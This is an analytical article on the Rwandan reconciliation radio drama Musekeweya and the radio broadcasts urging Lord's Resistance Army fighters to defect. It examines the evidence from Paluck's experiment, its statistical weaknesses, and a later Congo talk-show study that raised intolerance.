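# Radio that reduced violence: the Rwandan reconciliation soap opera and the messages urging Lord's Resistance Army fighters to defect

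## The two radio campaigns and the terms needed to judge them

Musekeweya ("New Dawn" in Kinyarwanda) is a weekly radio soap opera that has aired in Rwanda since 2004. Its makers want to help Rwandans live together again after the 1994 genocide, in which extremists from the Hutu majority led the killing of most of the country's Tutsi minority. The "come home" radio broadcasts urged members of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that filled its ranks by abducting children, to leave the group and told them how. The broadcasts began in northern Uganda and later spread to three neighbouring countries. Researchers call this defection messaging.

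Researchers have tested both campaigns more strictly than most peace projects, but only the LRA study measured violence. It counted deaths, attacks and people returning from the bush. In Rwanda, researchers asked listeners what they believed and what they thought other people did and approved of, and watched how they behaved in a group.

### Rwanda and Musekeweya

In the mid-2000s Rwanda had about 8.4 million people, roughly 84% of them Hutu, 15% Tutsi and 1% Twa, according to the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). Hutu and Tutsi had long shared a language, churches and villages, and they often intermarried. Anti-Tutsi violence in 1959, under colonial rule, widened the differences between them. In the 1990s, amid economic crisis and civil war, extremist Hutu politicians equated Tutsi civilians with the Tutsi rebels. The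 1994 genocide killed more than a tenth of the population in three months, including about three quarters of the Tutsi. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a talk station that went on air in 1993, worked anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary into its programmes and then incited violence. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott later attributed part of the killing to its broadcasts.

The rebels ended the genocide and formed a government, which set out to replace ethnic identities with a single Rwandan one. It outlawed references to ethnicity except in commemorating the genocide and prosecuting its crimes, according to *Between Fiction and Reality in Post-Genocide Rwanda* (2014), the psychologist Rezarta Bilali's reflections on working with the makers of Musekeweya. Paluck adds that the ban in effect covered any account of Rwandan history that strayed from the official one. Scholars whom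 Bilali cites think the policy may have backfired, because Rwandans still want to know a stranger's ethnicity while hiding their own, and they fall back on stereotypes that they have no public place to challenge. Meanwhile survivors, returning refugees and people accused of murder lived in the same villages, and community courts called gacaca tried people in front of their neighbours.

The Dutch non-profit Radio La Benevolencija made its drama for this setting. Its founder, the Austrian filmmaker George Weiss, was working on a television series against hate speech in Bosnia when he consulted the psychologist Ervin Staub and the trauma specialist Laurie Pearlman in 2001. According to Meredith May in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the two had just finished a reconciliation training programme in Rwanda and persuaded him to make something similar for radio there. The United Nations and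 the governments of Belgium and the Netherlands provided the first $1 million. Rwandan writers produce the episodes and Rwandan actors perform them. According to La Benevolencija's *Radio dramas*, the makers review the storyline every year in a workshop with academics, donors and government representatives. The government, which restricted talk of ethnicity, therefore has a say in a drama about it.

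Sources disagree about the year of the first broadcast, but 2004 is the best supported. Bilali gives that year, as do Paluck and the political scientist Donald Green in *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution* (2009) and The Communication Initiative in *Musekeweya Radio Drama*. Another Communication Initiative profile, *Radio La Benevolencija (RLB)*, dates the official launch of the Rwandan project to March 2004. *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, also has the broadcasts starting in 2004 and gives 2005 as the date of the evaluation. May instead dates the first broadcast to 2003.

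The story is about two villages, Bumanzi and Muhumuro, on facing hills with a fertile valley between them. Long ago, government representatives gave the whole valley to Bumanzi. Land is short, a drought hits Muhumuro hardest, and power-hungry leaders stoke the resentment until groups from Muhumuro attack Bumanzi, whose people later take revenge. The writers set a young couple, one from each village, against these leaders. *Love in the Time of Reconciliation*, by the radio journalist Michael Kavanagh, names them as Shema and Batamuliza. Unlike Romeo and Juliet, they survive, and they found a youth coalition for peace. After several rounds of violence, peace groups in both villages stop the fighting, and the plot turns to justice and reconciliation. In La Benevolencija's current outline, the villagers live in peace but face an influx of refugees from neighbouring countries and the new prejudices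 that come with it.

The villagers have different ethnic identities, but the script never calls anyone Hutu or Tutsi because censors would not have allowed it. Paluck and Green call the story a "transparent allegory" of relations between the two groups. Bilali is more careful about the parallel. The drama contains no genocide, both villages attack, and the makers wanted enough distance from real events that listeners would not identify with one village. But a story of mutual revenge does not match what happened to the Tutsi in 1994. Bilali recalls difficult discussions in the storyline workshops over whether the plot should have victims and perpetrators, or two groups that were each both.

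Musekeweya is education-entertainment, drama written to carry social or health messages. One of its writers' two aims is to teach listeners about the roots of violence. A wise man explains to village leaders where violence comes from, and a healer explains a traumatised character's symptoms to her. Their lessons draw on Staub's theory that prejudice and violence start from frustrated basic needs, such as security and a positive identity, and build up when people fail to think critically, dissent or step in. Listeners also learn that trauma is not madness and that people can heal by confiding in others.

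The other aim is to model conduct. The characters quote popular proverbs, keep the routines of rural life, make friends across the village divide and contradict overbearing leaders. A farmer listening could reject Staub's theory and still conclude that people like her do such things and that others approve. According to Bilali, the producers originally put their hopes in the teaching, expecting people who understood how violence grows to use that knowledge to resist it. Paluck designed her experiment to test the effects of teaching and modeling separately.

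Bilali reports that the audience was about 80% of the population. Only about half of the people in Paluck's sample owned a radio, and most of the rest listened with family or neighbours, so people usually heard episodes together and could argue about them.

### The Lord's Resistance Army and the "come home" broadcasts

In 1986 Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda at the head of a largely southern rebel force, and several groups in the north took up arms against him. By 1988 most had surrendered or disbanded, and Joseph Kony, who claimed spiritual powers, gathered what remained into the LRA. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2017), the working paper that became the main statistical study of the broadcasts, gives this account of the group's origin. *Uganda: Using Community Radio to Heal After Kony's War*, a 2012 report by the news agency IPS, says Kony began attacking his own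 people, the Acholi, in the mid-1990s. His fighters massacred villagers and abducted children to serve as soldiers. In 2004 *The power of radio helps to end Uganda's long war*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cited a United Nations figure of more than 30,000 abductions in a decade. Nobody has a firm count of the dead. The Monitor article quoted a UN figure of 200,000, and *The Reach of Radio* quotes a later UN figure of 100,000.

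The large majority of people in the LRA, the audience for the broadcasts, were there by force, and most wanted to leave, according to *Loosening Kony's Grip* (Lancaster and Cakaj, 2013), a study based partly on interviews with 22 former members. But the LRA had made many abductees loot, kidnap and kill in their own home communities, which left them with nowhere to return to. Uganda's Amnesty Act of 2000 offered a pardon to every fighter who gave up violence, but many in the bush thought it was government propaganda and had no way to check. Daniel Hillary Lagen, an officer who surrendered, told The Christian Science Monitor he had heard that the army would shoot or poison him if he gave himself up.

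Radio stations in the northern towns of Gulu and Lira tried to ease that fear. Parents spoke on air to their abducted children and promised them a welcome, though returnees did not always receive one. Former fighters came to the studio to show that they were alive and free. The best-known programme was *Dwog Paco*, Luo for "come back home", which John Lacambel hosted on Mega FM in Gulu. The Christian Science Monitor dates its launch to December 2003. The rebels were listening. Mega FM's programme officer told IPS that Kony had telephoned one of the station's talk shows in December 2002, two months after it opened. He and his deputies kept calling local stations until the government refused to allow such interviews without an official present.

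The Ugandan government and the LRA agreed a ceasefire during peace talks at Juba in 2006, but the talks collapsed in 2008. That December the armies of Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan, with American support, attacked the LRA's camps in northern Congo. LRA fighters took brutal revenge on nearby civilians and dispersed in small groups over north-eastern Congo, the east of the Central African Republic and western South Sudan. Lancaster and Cakaj compare the area to California in size. They estimated that by May 2013 only about 500 people remained in the LRA, roughly half of them combatants.

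Radio could reach such groups where little else could. The American charity Invisible Children and MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo, helped to build new stations and expand existing ones. Radio Zereda, a community station in the Central African Republic that once ran on a car battery, had an estimated broadcast radius of almost 200 kilometres in 2011. Armand and colleagues count 19 stations that broadcast defection messages between 2008 and 2015, over an area of almost 300,000 square kilometres. Foreign involvement benefited local stations and brought new forms of message, according to *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016). Radio was used alongside other methods. Lancaster and Cakaj describe leaflet drops, loudspeakers on helicopters and special sites where LRA members could surrender, all while Ugandan troops were hunting the same groups.

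The campaign's reputation and its statistics therefore come from different sources. The evidence for *Dwog Paco* in its first years is testimony. For example, an official of the Acholi traditional leaders' organisation told IPS that radio was the one tool that had really worked in bringing peace. The statistics come from Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), who describe the published version of *The Reach of Radio* as the first quantitative evaluation of its kind. The data cover 2008 to 2015, when most LRA activity took place in South Sudan, the Central African Republic and Congo, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. The measured effects thus come mostly from outside Uganda and concern a small, scattered and exhausted force far from home. They may not hold for the LRA that was still fighting around Gulu in 2003.

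### Beliefs, norms and fair comparisons

A personal belief is what someone privately holds to be true or right. A perceived social norm is what someone thinks others do (a descriptive norm) or should do (a prescriptive norm). Paluck asked Rwandan listeners how much they agreed with statements of each kind. "Recovery from trauma is possible" was used to measure a belief, and "There is mistrust in my community" was used to measure a descriptive norm. The statement that people who disagree with something should keep quiet was used to measure a prescriptive norm.

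A person's beliefs can conflict with the norms they follow. A man may think it wrong to shun the family next door but do it anyway because the whole village does. Paluck's division between beliefs and norms is somewhat debatable. She counts a parent's statement that they advise their children to marry within their group as a norm, but it could equally reflect what the parent privately thinks is right.

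In a group-randomized experiment, researchers assign whole communities to treatment or control. Paluck matched similar communities in pairs and chose at random which one of each pair would hear Musekeweya; the other heard a soap opera about health. Because Rwandans listen to the radio together, assigning individuals would have made the test artificial. But neighbours who listen and talk together tend to answer alike, so a fortieth person from one village adds less information than a first person from another. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per community and ρ is the share of all variation in the answers that lies between communities. Paluck interviewed 480 people, 40 in each community. If ρ were 0.05, the divisor would be 2.95, and the 480 interviews would carry about as much information as 163 independent ones. If ρ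 were zero, the divisor would be 1, and all 480 would count in full.

Researchers could not choose at random which parts of the LRA's territory had a signal, so Armand and colleagues relied on a natural experiment, a study that treats variation the researcher did not create as if it were random. Hills block FM signals, so one place may receive the broadcasts while another, equally far from the mast but behind a ridge, does not. If the ridge affects violence in no other way, a difference in killings between the two places can be attributed to the broadcasts. That condition is hard to meet, because hills can also hide fighters and slow down soldiers. Armand and colleagues therefore divided the map into squares of 14 by 14 kilometres and followed each square over the years as stations opened and expanded, which removes the influence of anything about a place that stays the same.

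Spillover is an effect on people who did not receive the broadcast but deal with those who did, as when a fighter without a radio learns of the amnesty from a comrade. It can distort a comparison in either direction. If the message spreads by word of mouth into areas without a signal, those areas become more like the areas with one, and the broadcasts look less effective than they are. If the LRA responds to the broadcasts by moving its attacks out of range, the broadcasts look more effective than they are. Paluck and Green tried to prevent spillover in Rwanda by pairing communities far enough apart that they did not share markets.

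IPS found that radio workers in northern Uganda often contrast their record with that of Rwandan radio in 1994. The contrast raises the question of symmetry, or whether persuasion can prevent killing as readily as it can cause it. The answer may depend on whether "as readily" refers to the size of the effects, the mechanism behind them, the conditions they require or how easily they can be reversed.

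## The randomized experiment with the reconciliation soap opera in Rwanda

Paluck ran her group-randomized experiment during Musekeweya's first year on air, to test the effects of its teaching and of its characters' example separately. She published the results on beliefs, norms and behaviour as sole author. Paluck and Green used the same fieldwork to ask whether the drama made Rwandans more willing to disagree with each other and less inclined to leave decisions to officials.

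### How the experiment worked

Paluck contacted La Benevolencija in 2003, after reading about its plans on a website, and spent a month running focus groups for it in rural Rwanda. She and Green then evaluated the drama without a fee, while the organisation's donors and academic grants paid for the fieldwork. La Benevolencija required them to test whether listeners accepted the specific messages written by its consulting psychologists, Staub and Pearlman, and to include Twa, genocide survivors and prisoners as well as ordinary villagers. Evaluators who work this closely with a sponsor may lean towards finding success, but that is less of a worry than usual here because the results contradict La Benevolencija's main hope, that listeners would absorb the teaching.

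The researchers chose eight ordinary communities, two in each of four regions, along with two survivor communities, two Twa communities and two prisons. Before the random draw, they paired each site with the most similar one of its kind. At each site they picked 40 adults at random from official lists, with no more than one from any family. Most participants were farmers, and 69% said they had lost at least one relative in 1994.

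Paluck's article reports on 12 communities and 480 people, while Paluck and Green's reports on 14 and 556 because it includes the prisons. Yale's ethics board would not let the researchers use the prisoners' data in academic work, because the prison authorities had kept the right to exclude some inmates. Paluck and Green collected the data anyway, as consultants to La Benevolencija, and at first left them out of their academic writing. Paluck later moved to Harvard, whose board allowed the data to be used after hearing that prison staff had stayed away from the listening sessions and had not interfered. Paluck and Green's article covers the same experiment with a seventh pair added, so its agreement with Paluck's is not a replication.

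Once a month for a year, Rwandan research assistants brought a portable stereo to each community and played that month's four 20-minute episodes to the group, for a total of 48 episodes, or 16 hours. The research team bought local drinks, and the assistants sat and listened with everyone else but never started or steered a discussion. On average, between 35 and 36 of the 40 people came each time.

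The control communities met in the same way to hear Urunana ("Hand in Hand"), a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS, so the two groups differed only in what they heard. If the control communities had heard nothing, any difference at the end of the year might have come from the monthly gatherings, the drinks or the company. The two dramas were also alike in many ways: love stories figured in 27% of Musekeweya's episodes and 25% of Urunana's, and one of Musekeweya's scriptwriters had previously worked on Urunana. Paluck and Green coded the scripts and found open disagreement with leaders or peers in 56% of Musekeweya's episodes and in none of Urunana's. Because the design measures the difference between two programmes, a result could in principle come from an effect of Urunana on its own listeners.

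Musekeweya was on national radio throughout the year, so Paluck asked the control communities not to listen to it. In return, she promised each of them a stereo and the whole series on 14 cassettes at the end of the year, and she promised the Musekeweya communities the same.

At the end of the year a larger team spent three days in each community. Interviewers read statements aloud, and participants pointed to one of four circles, the smallest for strong disagreement and the largest for strong agreement. The team also held focus groups, staged a role-play and watched each group decide what to do with its new stereo.

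### What changed in the interviews

The table gives Paluck's estimates from the interviews in 12 communities, leaving out the questions on health.

| Statement or scale | Type, as Paluck classed it | Change the makers wanted | Estimated change (probits) | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | More agreement | +0.04 | .85 |
| Mass violence comes suddenly | Belief | Less agreement | −0.004 | .92 |
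| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | Belief | More agreement | −0.01 | .38 |
| Intermarriage contributes to peace | Belief | More agreement | −0.12 | .47 |
| Traumatised people are "crazy" | Belief | Less agreement | −0.004 | .99 |
| Perpetrators can be traumatised | Belief | More agreement | +0.08 | .62 |
| Recovery from trauma is possible | Belief | More agreement | −0.15 | .05 |
| My children need not marry within our group | Norm | More agreement | +0.28 | .01 |
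| It is not naive to trust | Norm | More agreement | +0.14 | .04 |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | Less agreement | −0.10 | .52 |
| We should speak up when we disagree | Norm | More agreement | +0.29 | .01 |
| I should talk about painful experiences | Norm | More agreement | +0.22 | .04 |
| Empathy with other Rwandans (four questions) | Neither | More empathy | +0.17 | .04 |

A probit is a unit from a model in which everyone has a hidden leaning towards agreement, and these leanings follow a bell curve across the population. A change of 0.28 probits means that the programme moved people's leanings by 0.28 of a standard deviation. For example, someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within the group would have about a 40% chance after a year of Musekeweya. Paluck and Green make the same conversion for dissent: someone with a 30% chance of strongly agreeing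 that one should speak up would move to 40%.

None of the beliefs moved in the direction the makers wanted, and two moved in the opposite direction. Musekeweya listeners were less likely than the control group to think that people can recover from trauma, scoring 3.29 against 3.49 on the four-point scale. In the focus groups, they blamed "evil people" in 17.4% of their comments on the causes of violence, compared with 4.9% in the control groups, although the makers wanted to show that ordinary people become violent through ordinary psychological processes.

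The control group's answers partly explain why beliefs did not change. People who had never followed Musekeweya already agreed strongly that violence builds up from small acts (an average of about 3.6 out of 4) and that intermarriage helps peace (3.65), so the programme had little room to raise either score. Agreement that violence comes suddenly averaged 2.8, which left more room for change, but it did not change either. Many participants told the interviewers that this statement was true. They had noticed tension before 1994, but the killing still surprised them, and one said it "fell upon us like a sudden rain". Paluck concludes that people resist messages about events they have lived through, which fits these answers. The same messages might still persuade listeners with no memory of a genocide.

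Musekeweya shifted answers to four of the five norm items in the intended direction, but not to "There is mistrust in my community". It also did not make people more likely to talk about trauma. In both groups, 83% said they had already confided in someone, so the program raised approval of something most people had already done.

Listeners also became no more willing to mix with people from other groups. Paluck and Green measured social distance with four questions about whether participants would greet, work with, or share beer or food with someone from another religion, region or ethnicity, and whether they would let their child marry that person's child. The estimated effect was −0.03 on a four-point scale, with a standard error of about 0.09 after allowing for the pairing. The questions were demanding because they described the other person as someone who had harmed a member of the participant's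 own group. A parent might stop telling a daughter to marry within the group and still refuse a family that had done such harm. Bilali later listed "less social distance" among the experiment's findings, but Paluck and Green's table shows no reduction, and J-PAL's summary matches the table.

The health questions gave Paluck a check on the method, because the control group, which listened to Urunana, should have done better on them. Control listeners were more likely to agree that every pregnant woman should have an AIDS test, which she classed as a norm, but only by about one percentage point, since 95% of all participants already agreed. The groups did not differ reliably on the two health beliefs. Urunana therefore also appears to have changed a norm but not beliefs, though this is weak support because there was so little room for change.

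### What listeners did in groups

People were more guarded in front of their neighbours than in private. In the interviews, 80% of participants agreed that there was mistrust in their community, with no difference between the Musekeweya listeners and the control group. Paluck and Green then raised the question in single-sex focus groups of ten. Outside the survivor communities, more than 60% of the control listeners' comments denied that there was mistrust, compared with fewer than 20% of the Musekeweya listeners' comments. In survivor communities, nobody in either condition denied it. Paluck and Green suggest that survivors risk less when they contradict the official message of unity because they belong to the same ethnic group as the government.

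The role-play dealt more directly with violence. The researchers played participants an unfinished radio scene in which famine drives the people of a neighbouring village towards the border. One character wants to take up traditional weapons and turn them back, and another wants to share what little there is. Groups then acted out an ending. Every group in both conditions decided to welcome the refugees, so the role-play showed no difference in willingness to use force.

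Paluck and Green found a difference in how the groups planned to feed the refugees, but their account of it is inconsistent. They write that Musekeweya groups never asked the government or an aid organisation for help, while 16 of the control groups' 21 comments on the matter were such requests. Yet the overview table in the accepted manuscript shows eight appeals to the government by Musekeweya groups, four in the prison and four among survivors, and only six by control groups, all in one southern community. They also write that survivors who had heard Musekeweya called on the government almost as often as they offered their own help. J-PAL repeats the stronger claim that Musekeweya groups never asked for outside help. The table does show that Musekeweya groups offered their own food and shelter more often than control groups, 15 times against 4, so this part of the finding is safer to use.

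The stereo was the best measure of behaviour, because participants did not know that anyone was recording what they did. At a farewell party in each community, a research assistant presented the stereo and the cassettes and suggested that the group decide on the spot how to share them and pay for batteries. Two researchers at the back wrote down the discussion by hand. In the control groups, Paluck often saw the first speaker propose giving everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. In the Musekeweya groups someone usually objected, suggesting for example that the group look after the stereo together or elect a member to do so, and people pointed out that they had already managed to meet all year. Paluck counted the opinions that departed from the first proposal and the remarks about the group's ability to cooperate. Across the 12 communities, she counted seven of each in the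 Musekeweya groups and one of each in the control groups.

Two features of the setting may have contributed to this difference. The villagers had known for a year that a stereo was coming, so some may have discussed it beforehand. The Musekeweya listeners were also getting cassettes of a story they had followed together, while the control listeners were getting cassettes of one that the researchers had asked them to avoid. A group may argue harder over who keeps the tapes of a favourite programme, regardless of what it learned from the programme about dissent.

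### The problem of few groups

The experiment randomized communities, so the evidence on group behaviour consists of six pairs of communities in Paluck's article and seven in Paluck and Green's. The next table shows the pairs, using Paluck and Green's figures. Each cell lists the control community first and the Musekeweya community second.

| Pair | Average agreement with "I should keep quiet" (1 to 4) | Dissenting opinions about the stereo | Cooperative remarks about the stereo |
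|---|---|---|---|
| West | 2.14 / 2.03 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Northwest | 2.29 / 2.27 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Northeast | 2.44 / 2.31 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| South | 2.41 / 2.16 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Twa | 2.70 / 2.11 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Survivors | 2.19 / 1.90 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Prisons | 2.57 / 1.70 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 |

An exact test assumes only that the programmes were assigned at random. If Musekeweya had no effect on how a group discussed the stereo, then in any pair with unequal scores, the higher-scoring community was as likely to have drawn the health programme as Musekeweya. Pairs with equal scores do not show a direction, so the test leaves them out. Of the six pairs in Paluck's article, four differ in the number of dissenting opinions, and the Musekeweya community has more in all four. If there was no effect, these four pairs had 2⁴ = 16 equally likely outcomes. Musekeweya leads in all four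 pairs in one outcome, and the control leads in all four in another, so the two-sided probability of a result this lopsided is 2/16, or 1/8. The cooperative remarks also differ in four pairs, all in Musekeweya's favour, so the probability is again 1/8.

Paluck reports p below .05 for each behaviour, whereas the figure of 1/8 is calculated here from her published counts. The difference seems to come from the choice of test. She describes hers as a test for matched pairs and reports a z statistic of 2.3. With her counts, the usual approximation for matched pairs gives z of about 1.95, which puts p just above .05. The version for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing, gives 2.27. Paluck and Green report both versions for their seven pairs, and recalculating from the counts gives the same two figures.

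With the prisons included, five of the seven pairs differ on each behaviour, which lowers the exact probability to 1/16. Adding the two counts together strengthens the result. All six of Paluck's pairs then differ in the same direction, for a probability of 1/32, and all seven of Paluck and Green's do, for 1/64. Paluck also reports a joint p value of about .02 for the two behaviours. The stereo discussions are therefore evidence of an effect, but they do not establish separate effects on dissent and cooperation. The totals are also small enough for one missed remark to matter. When seven researchers wrote down the role-plays by hand, four of them averaged 14 lines per scene and the other three averaged 8.

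The interview question on dissent gives stronger evidence. In all seven pairs the Musekeweya community agreed less with keeping quiet, which gives an exact probability of 1/64, although in the Northwest the gap was only 0.02. On the four-point scale, the gap averages 0.13 in the four ordinary pairs, 0.29 among survivors, 0.59 among the Twa and 0.87 in the prisons. Paluck and Green describe a "remarkable homogeneity" across communities, which is true of the effect's direction but not its size. Both articles put the effect on this question at between 0.26 and 0.29 probits, although Paluck's estimate ought to be smaller because it leaves out the prisons, where the gap is widest.

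The problem is worse for the focus groups and the role-play, because Paluck and Green held these in only four of the seven pairs. Even if all four pairs differed in the same direction, the exact two-sided p-value could not fall below 1/8. Three pairs differ on denials of mistrust, which gives a p-value of 1/4.

Paluck analysed the interviews person by person and corrected for the likelihood that neighbours answer alike. She reports that the correction made little difference, because answers varied almost as much within communities as between them. Some of her standard errors, which measure how far an estimate could be off by chance, are too small to be right. Even if all 480 answers were independent, the standard error of a comparison between two equal halves should be at least about 0.09 probits (1 divided by the square root of 480 × ¼). Paluck reports 0.04 for intermarriage, 0.07 for dissent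 and 0.03 for talking about trauma. The correction is known to fail when there are few communities, especially when the model includes a separate term for each pair. In Paluck and Green's larger sample, the standard error on the dissent question drops from 0.084 to 0.062 when they add those terms.

The p values in Paluck's table are larger than these standard errors imply. An estimate of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.03 would normally have a p value far below .001, but she reports .04 and does not explain the difference. J-PAL links to the data, so anyone could repeat the exact test for every interview question. Until someone does, the results on intermarriage and dissent deserve more confidence than those on trust, trauma and empathy, which all have p values of .04. Paluck and Green set a threshold of about .006 to allow for the number of outcomes they had examined, which the dissent result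 passes but a p value of .04 does not.

### Whether the norm questions measured norms

The interviewers asked participants how far they agreed that they advised their own children, or would advise any they had later, to marry within the group. This statement is about the speaker's own conduct, whereas a question about a perceived social norm could ask how many people in the village would approve of a mixed marriage. The statement about trauma concerned "my mental health", and "It is naive to trust" could just as well be a personal belief. The dissent statement appears as "we should keep quiet" in Paluck's article but as "I should keep quiet" in the questionnaire that Paluck and Green reproduce. They also give the Kinyarwanda words that expressed the choice, *ndabivuga* ("I speak") and *ndicecekera* ("I keep quiet"), which are both in the first person singular.

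The study also measured each norm with a single statement, so an odd phrase or a loose translation could produce or hide a result. Paluck and Green had to discard a question elsewhere in the questionnaire because of a translation error. The only statement that plainly describes what other people do is "There is mistrust in my community", and responses to it did not change. The evidence for changed norms therefore concerns what people think others should do, or what they themselves would do.

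Staub and Pearlman made a similar objection in a published commentary. They had a stake in the dispute, because they had written the messages that listeners failed to take up. In her reply, *What's in a Norm?* (2009), Paluck argued that answers to the disputed questions correlate with people's perceptions of public opinion and with their public behaviour, but not with their private behaviour. This supports her case but doesn't settle it, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so a purely personal conviction would also correlate with perceived public opinion. Paluck also accepted in the reply that the measurement needed further testing.

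The Communication Initiative's *La Benevolencija Reconciliation Radio Project*, an earlier summary of the first-year evaluation report, describes the programme's normative impact as "tolerant and conciliatory attitudes and behaviours". This sense of "normative" is broader than perceptions of what others do or expect, and it fits the questions better.

The results still support a distinction between norms and beliefs. The four statements on which answers shifted as the makers intended all concern conduct: whom one's children should marry, whether to speak up, whether to talk about pain and whether to trust. Nearly all the statements on which answers did not shift as intended are claims about how the world works, such as where violence comes from or whether trauma heals. Musekeweya listeners were no more convinced than the control group that intermarriage brings peace, but they were less likely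 to tell their children to marry within the group. They may have changed their view of what their neighbours expected or only of their own duties, but in either case the change did not come from accepting the makers' theory.

### Pleasing the researchers, and controls who may have listened

After a year of visits from a team connected with the programme, participants might have given the answers they thought the team wanted. Paluck replies that people trying to please would have agreed with everything Musekeweya taught, but its listeners rejected some of its lessons and became no more willing to mix with outsiders. She adds that the control listeners showed the same uneven pattern on health, and that the stereo discussions took place when people believed the study was over.

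The argument is persuasive for beliefs that had room to change. A participant eager to please could easily have denied that violence comes suddenly, but Musekeweya listeners did not. The argument is weaker for norms, because a listener could pick up "speak up when you disagree", the drama's simplest message, as the approved answer while missing a lesson about frustrated needs. For dissent, the stereo result is a better defence against this concern, despite its small counts.

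Paluck points out that if control participants listened to Musekeweya at home, the two groups would become more alike and the measured effect would be smaller than the true one. She also thought such listening was rare, because the drama was new, had no loyal following yet and competed with three programmes on other stations. When research assistants casually mentioned the drama halfway through the year, control participants did not seem to know its main characters. Paluck and Green add that the results were no different for people who owned a radio, who could most easily have broken the rule. However, the request not to listen may have had a side effect, because it showed the control communities which programme the visitors cared about and came with a promise of that programme as a reward.

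### Organised listening, violence and time

In the experiment, a team visited each village every month, bought drinks and played 80 minutes of a radio drama to a group that had agreed to come. People listening to national radio get no such visits and can switch it off. The estimates therefore apply to committed group listening and cannot be turned into a persuasion rate for the broadcast.

The study did not measure violence. Rwanda was at peace in 2004 and 2005, and 14 communities would have been far too few to detect a change in something so rare. Paluck connects her results to violence through other scholars' work on the genocide, which found that many killers acted less from personal hatred than because authorities, peers and the media made killing seem proper and necessary. If so, a programme that makes dissent acceptable affects something that mattered in 1994. But the experiment did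 not test this inference about how killing happens, and disagreeing about who keeps a stereo is very different from defying an armed official.

The questionnaire did include two items closer to the subject. Interviewers asked participants to respond to the statement "I am helpless to prevent violence in my community", and to say what they would think and do if a relative died suddenly and they heard that a neighbour had poisoned him. Neither article reports the answers.

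The best hint of how dissent might fare under pressure comes from the Northwest, which had been the base of Hutu extremism and which the government watched closely. In the pair of communities there, Musekeweya listeners barely differed from the control group on whether to keep quiet, and neither group raised a dissenting opinion about the stereo. The Musekeweya group did speak more openly about mistrust and more hopefully about cooperating. Paluck and Green infer that the drama improved relations among neighbours but could not make people speak out under surveillance. This is plausible but, as they acknowledge, rests on a single pair of communities.

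It is also unclear how long the changes lasted. The control communities received the cassettes when the year ended, and a year later the two groups' answers had converged, as Paluck and Green had expected. The control listeners may have caught up after hearing the drama, or the original listeners may have drifted back to their old answers. These explanations are hard to separate because both groups had by then received the programme.

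Paluck suspects that much of the programme's effect came from the conversation around it. Listeners cried out when a character was beaten, called encouragement to the heroine and traded proverbs with the characters. They gave the heroine's name to pretty girls in the village and the villain's name to accused killers. People listening in a group also see how the others react, and so learn what they approve of. The group's behaviour may even have changed first, and people may then have revised their idea of what was normal. Paluck could not separate these possibilities, because every group in the experiment listened together and talked as much as it liked. She therefore began another experiment, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which she randomly assigned a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss what they had heard.

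## Later experiments with peace radio, including one that made listeners less tolerant

Paluck suspected that conversation among listeners had produced much of Musekeweya's effect, which would mean that producers could strengthen peace radio by getting people to talk more. She tested this in eastern Congo, which was still violent. Listeners who were encouraged to talk did talk more, but they ended up less tolerant than people who had heard only a soap opera. Bilali and her colleagues have since studied radio dramas in Rwanda, Burundi, Congo and Burkina Faso. Their results are mostly mildly positive but hard to compare because the methods differ so much.

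### A talk show in eastern Congo

Paluck (2010), in *Is it better not to talk?*, reported a year-long experiment that randomized what radio stations aired. She divided eastern Congo into non-overlapping broadcast regions, sorted them into strata, and randomly chose half of them. Stations in every region aired a new soap opera about conflict and cooperation between groups. Stations in the chosen half also aired a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss these themes and to consider tolerant opinions and other groups' points of view. The talk show used the soap opera to promote extended contact, or learning that members of one's own group have friends in another.

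Talk show listeners discussed more than people who heard only the soap opera, but they were also more intolerant, more mindful of grievances and less likely to help community members they disliked. According to an early summary of the results that the economist Chris Blattman quoted on his blog, the researchers measured helping behavior by donations of food aid. The talk show had some positive effect on democratic attitudes, but, as Blattman read the summary, it also made listeners more inclined to think that violence is sometimes justified in politics.

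Both halves of the region heard the soap opera, so comparing them estimates only the effect of adding the talk show. The experiment therefore does not show that peace radio as a whole backfired. If the soap opera raised tolerance by more than the talk show lowered it, talk show listeners could still have ended the year more tolerant than people who had heard neither programme. If the talk show attracted more quarrelsome people than the soap opera did, that would also explain some of the difference between the two audiences.

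Blattman doubted that the result would generalise, and asked whether the same experiment with a different presenter would have turned out the same way. Adding more regions would not answer his question, because every region in the treatment group heard the same show. The experiment can estimate the effect of this talk show with some precision, but it provides little evidence about talk shows in general. Experiments on Musekeweya have the same limitation, because it is also a single programme.

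Even so, the result weakens the common belief that peace programmes work by getting people to talk and learn what their neighbours think, which makes tolerance seem normal. This assumes that the neighbours are tolerant. Suppose seven out of ten people in a village privately resent another group, and each of them thinks only half of the others do. If they all speak frankly about a talk show, each learns that resentment is more common than they had thought, so hostility seems more normal even though nobody's own beliefs have changed. The same conversation would help in a village where seven out of ten people were privately tolerant.

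In a related effect that psychologists call group polarization, people who discuss a question together tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Paluck's full title includes the term. But a talk show could also do harm just by reminding people of old injuries, and the finding that listeners were more mindful of grievances fits either explanation.

Rwandan listeners had talked a great deal too, and their norms moved mostly in the intended direction. But they may have kept their grievances to themselves, because ethnicity was a forbidden subject and research assistants sat among them. In Rwanda, Paluck and Green counted it as progress when Musekeweya listeners stopped denying mistrust in their community, whereas in Congo greater awareness of grievances counted as harm because it came with intolerance and smaller donations. A survey measuring only whether people spoke more openly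 about conflict would have recorded a success in both countries.

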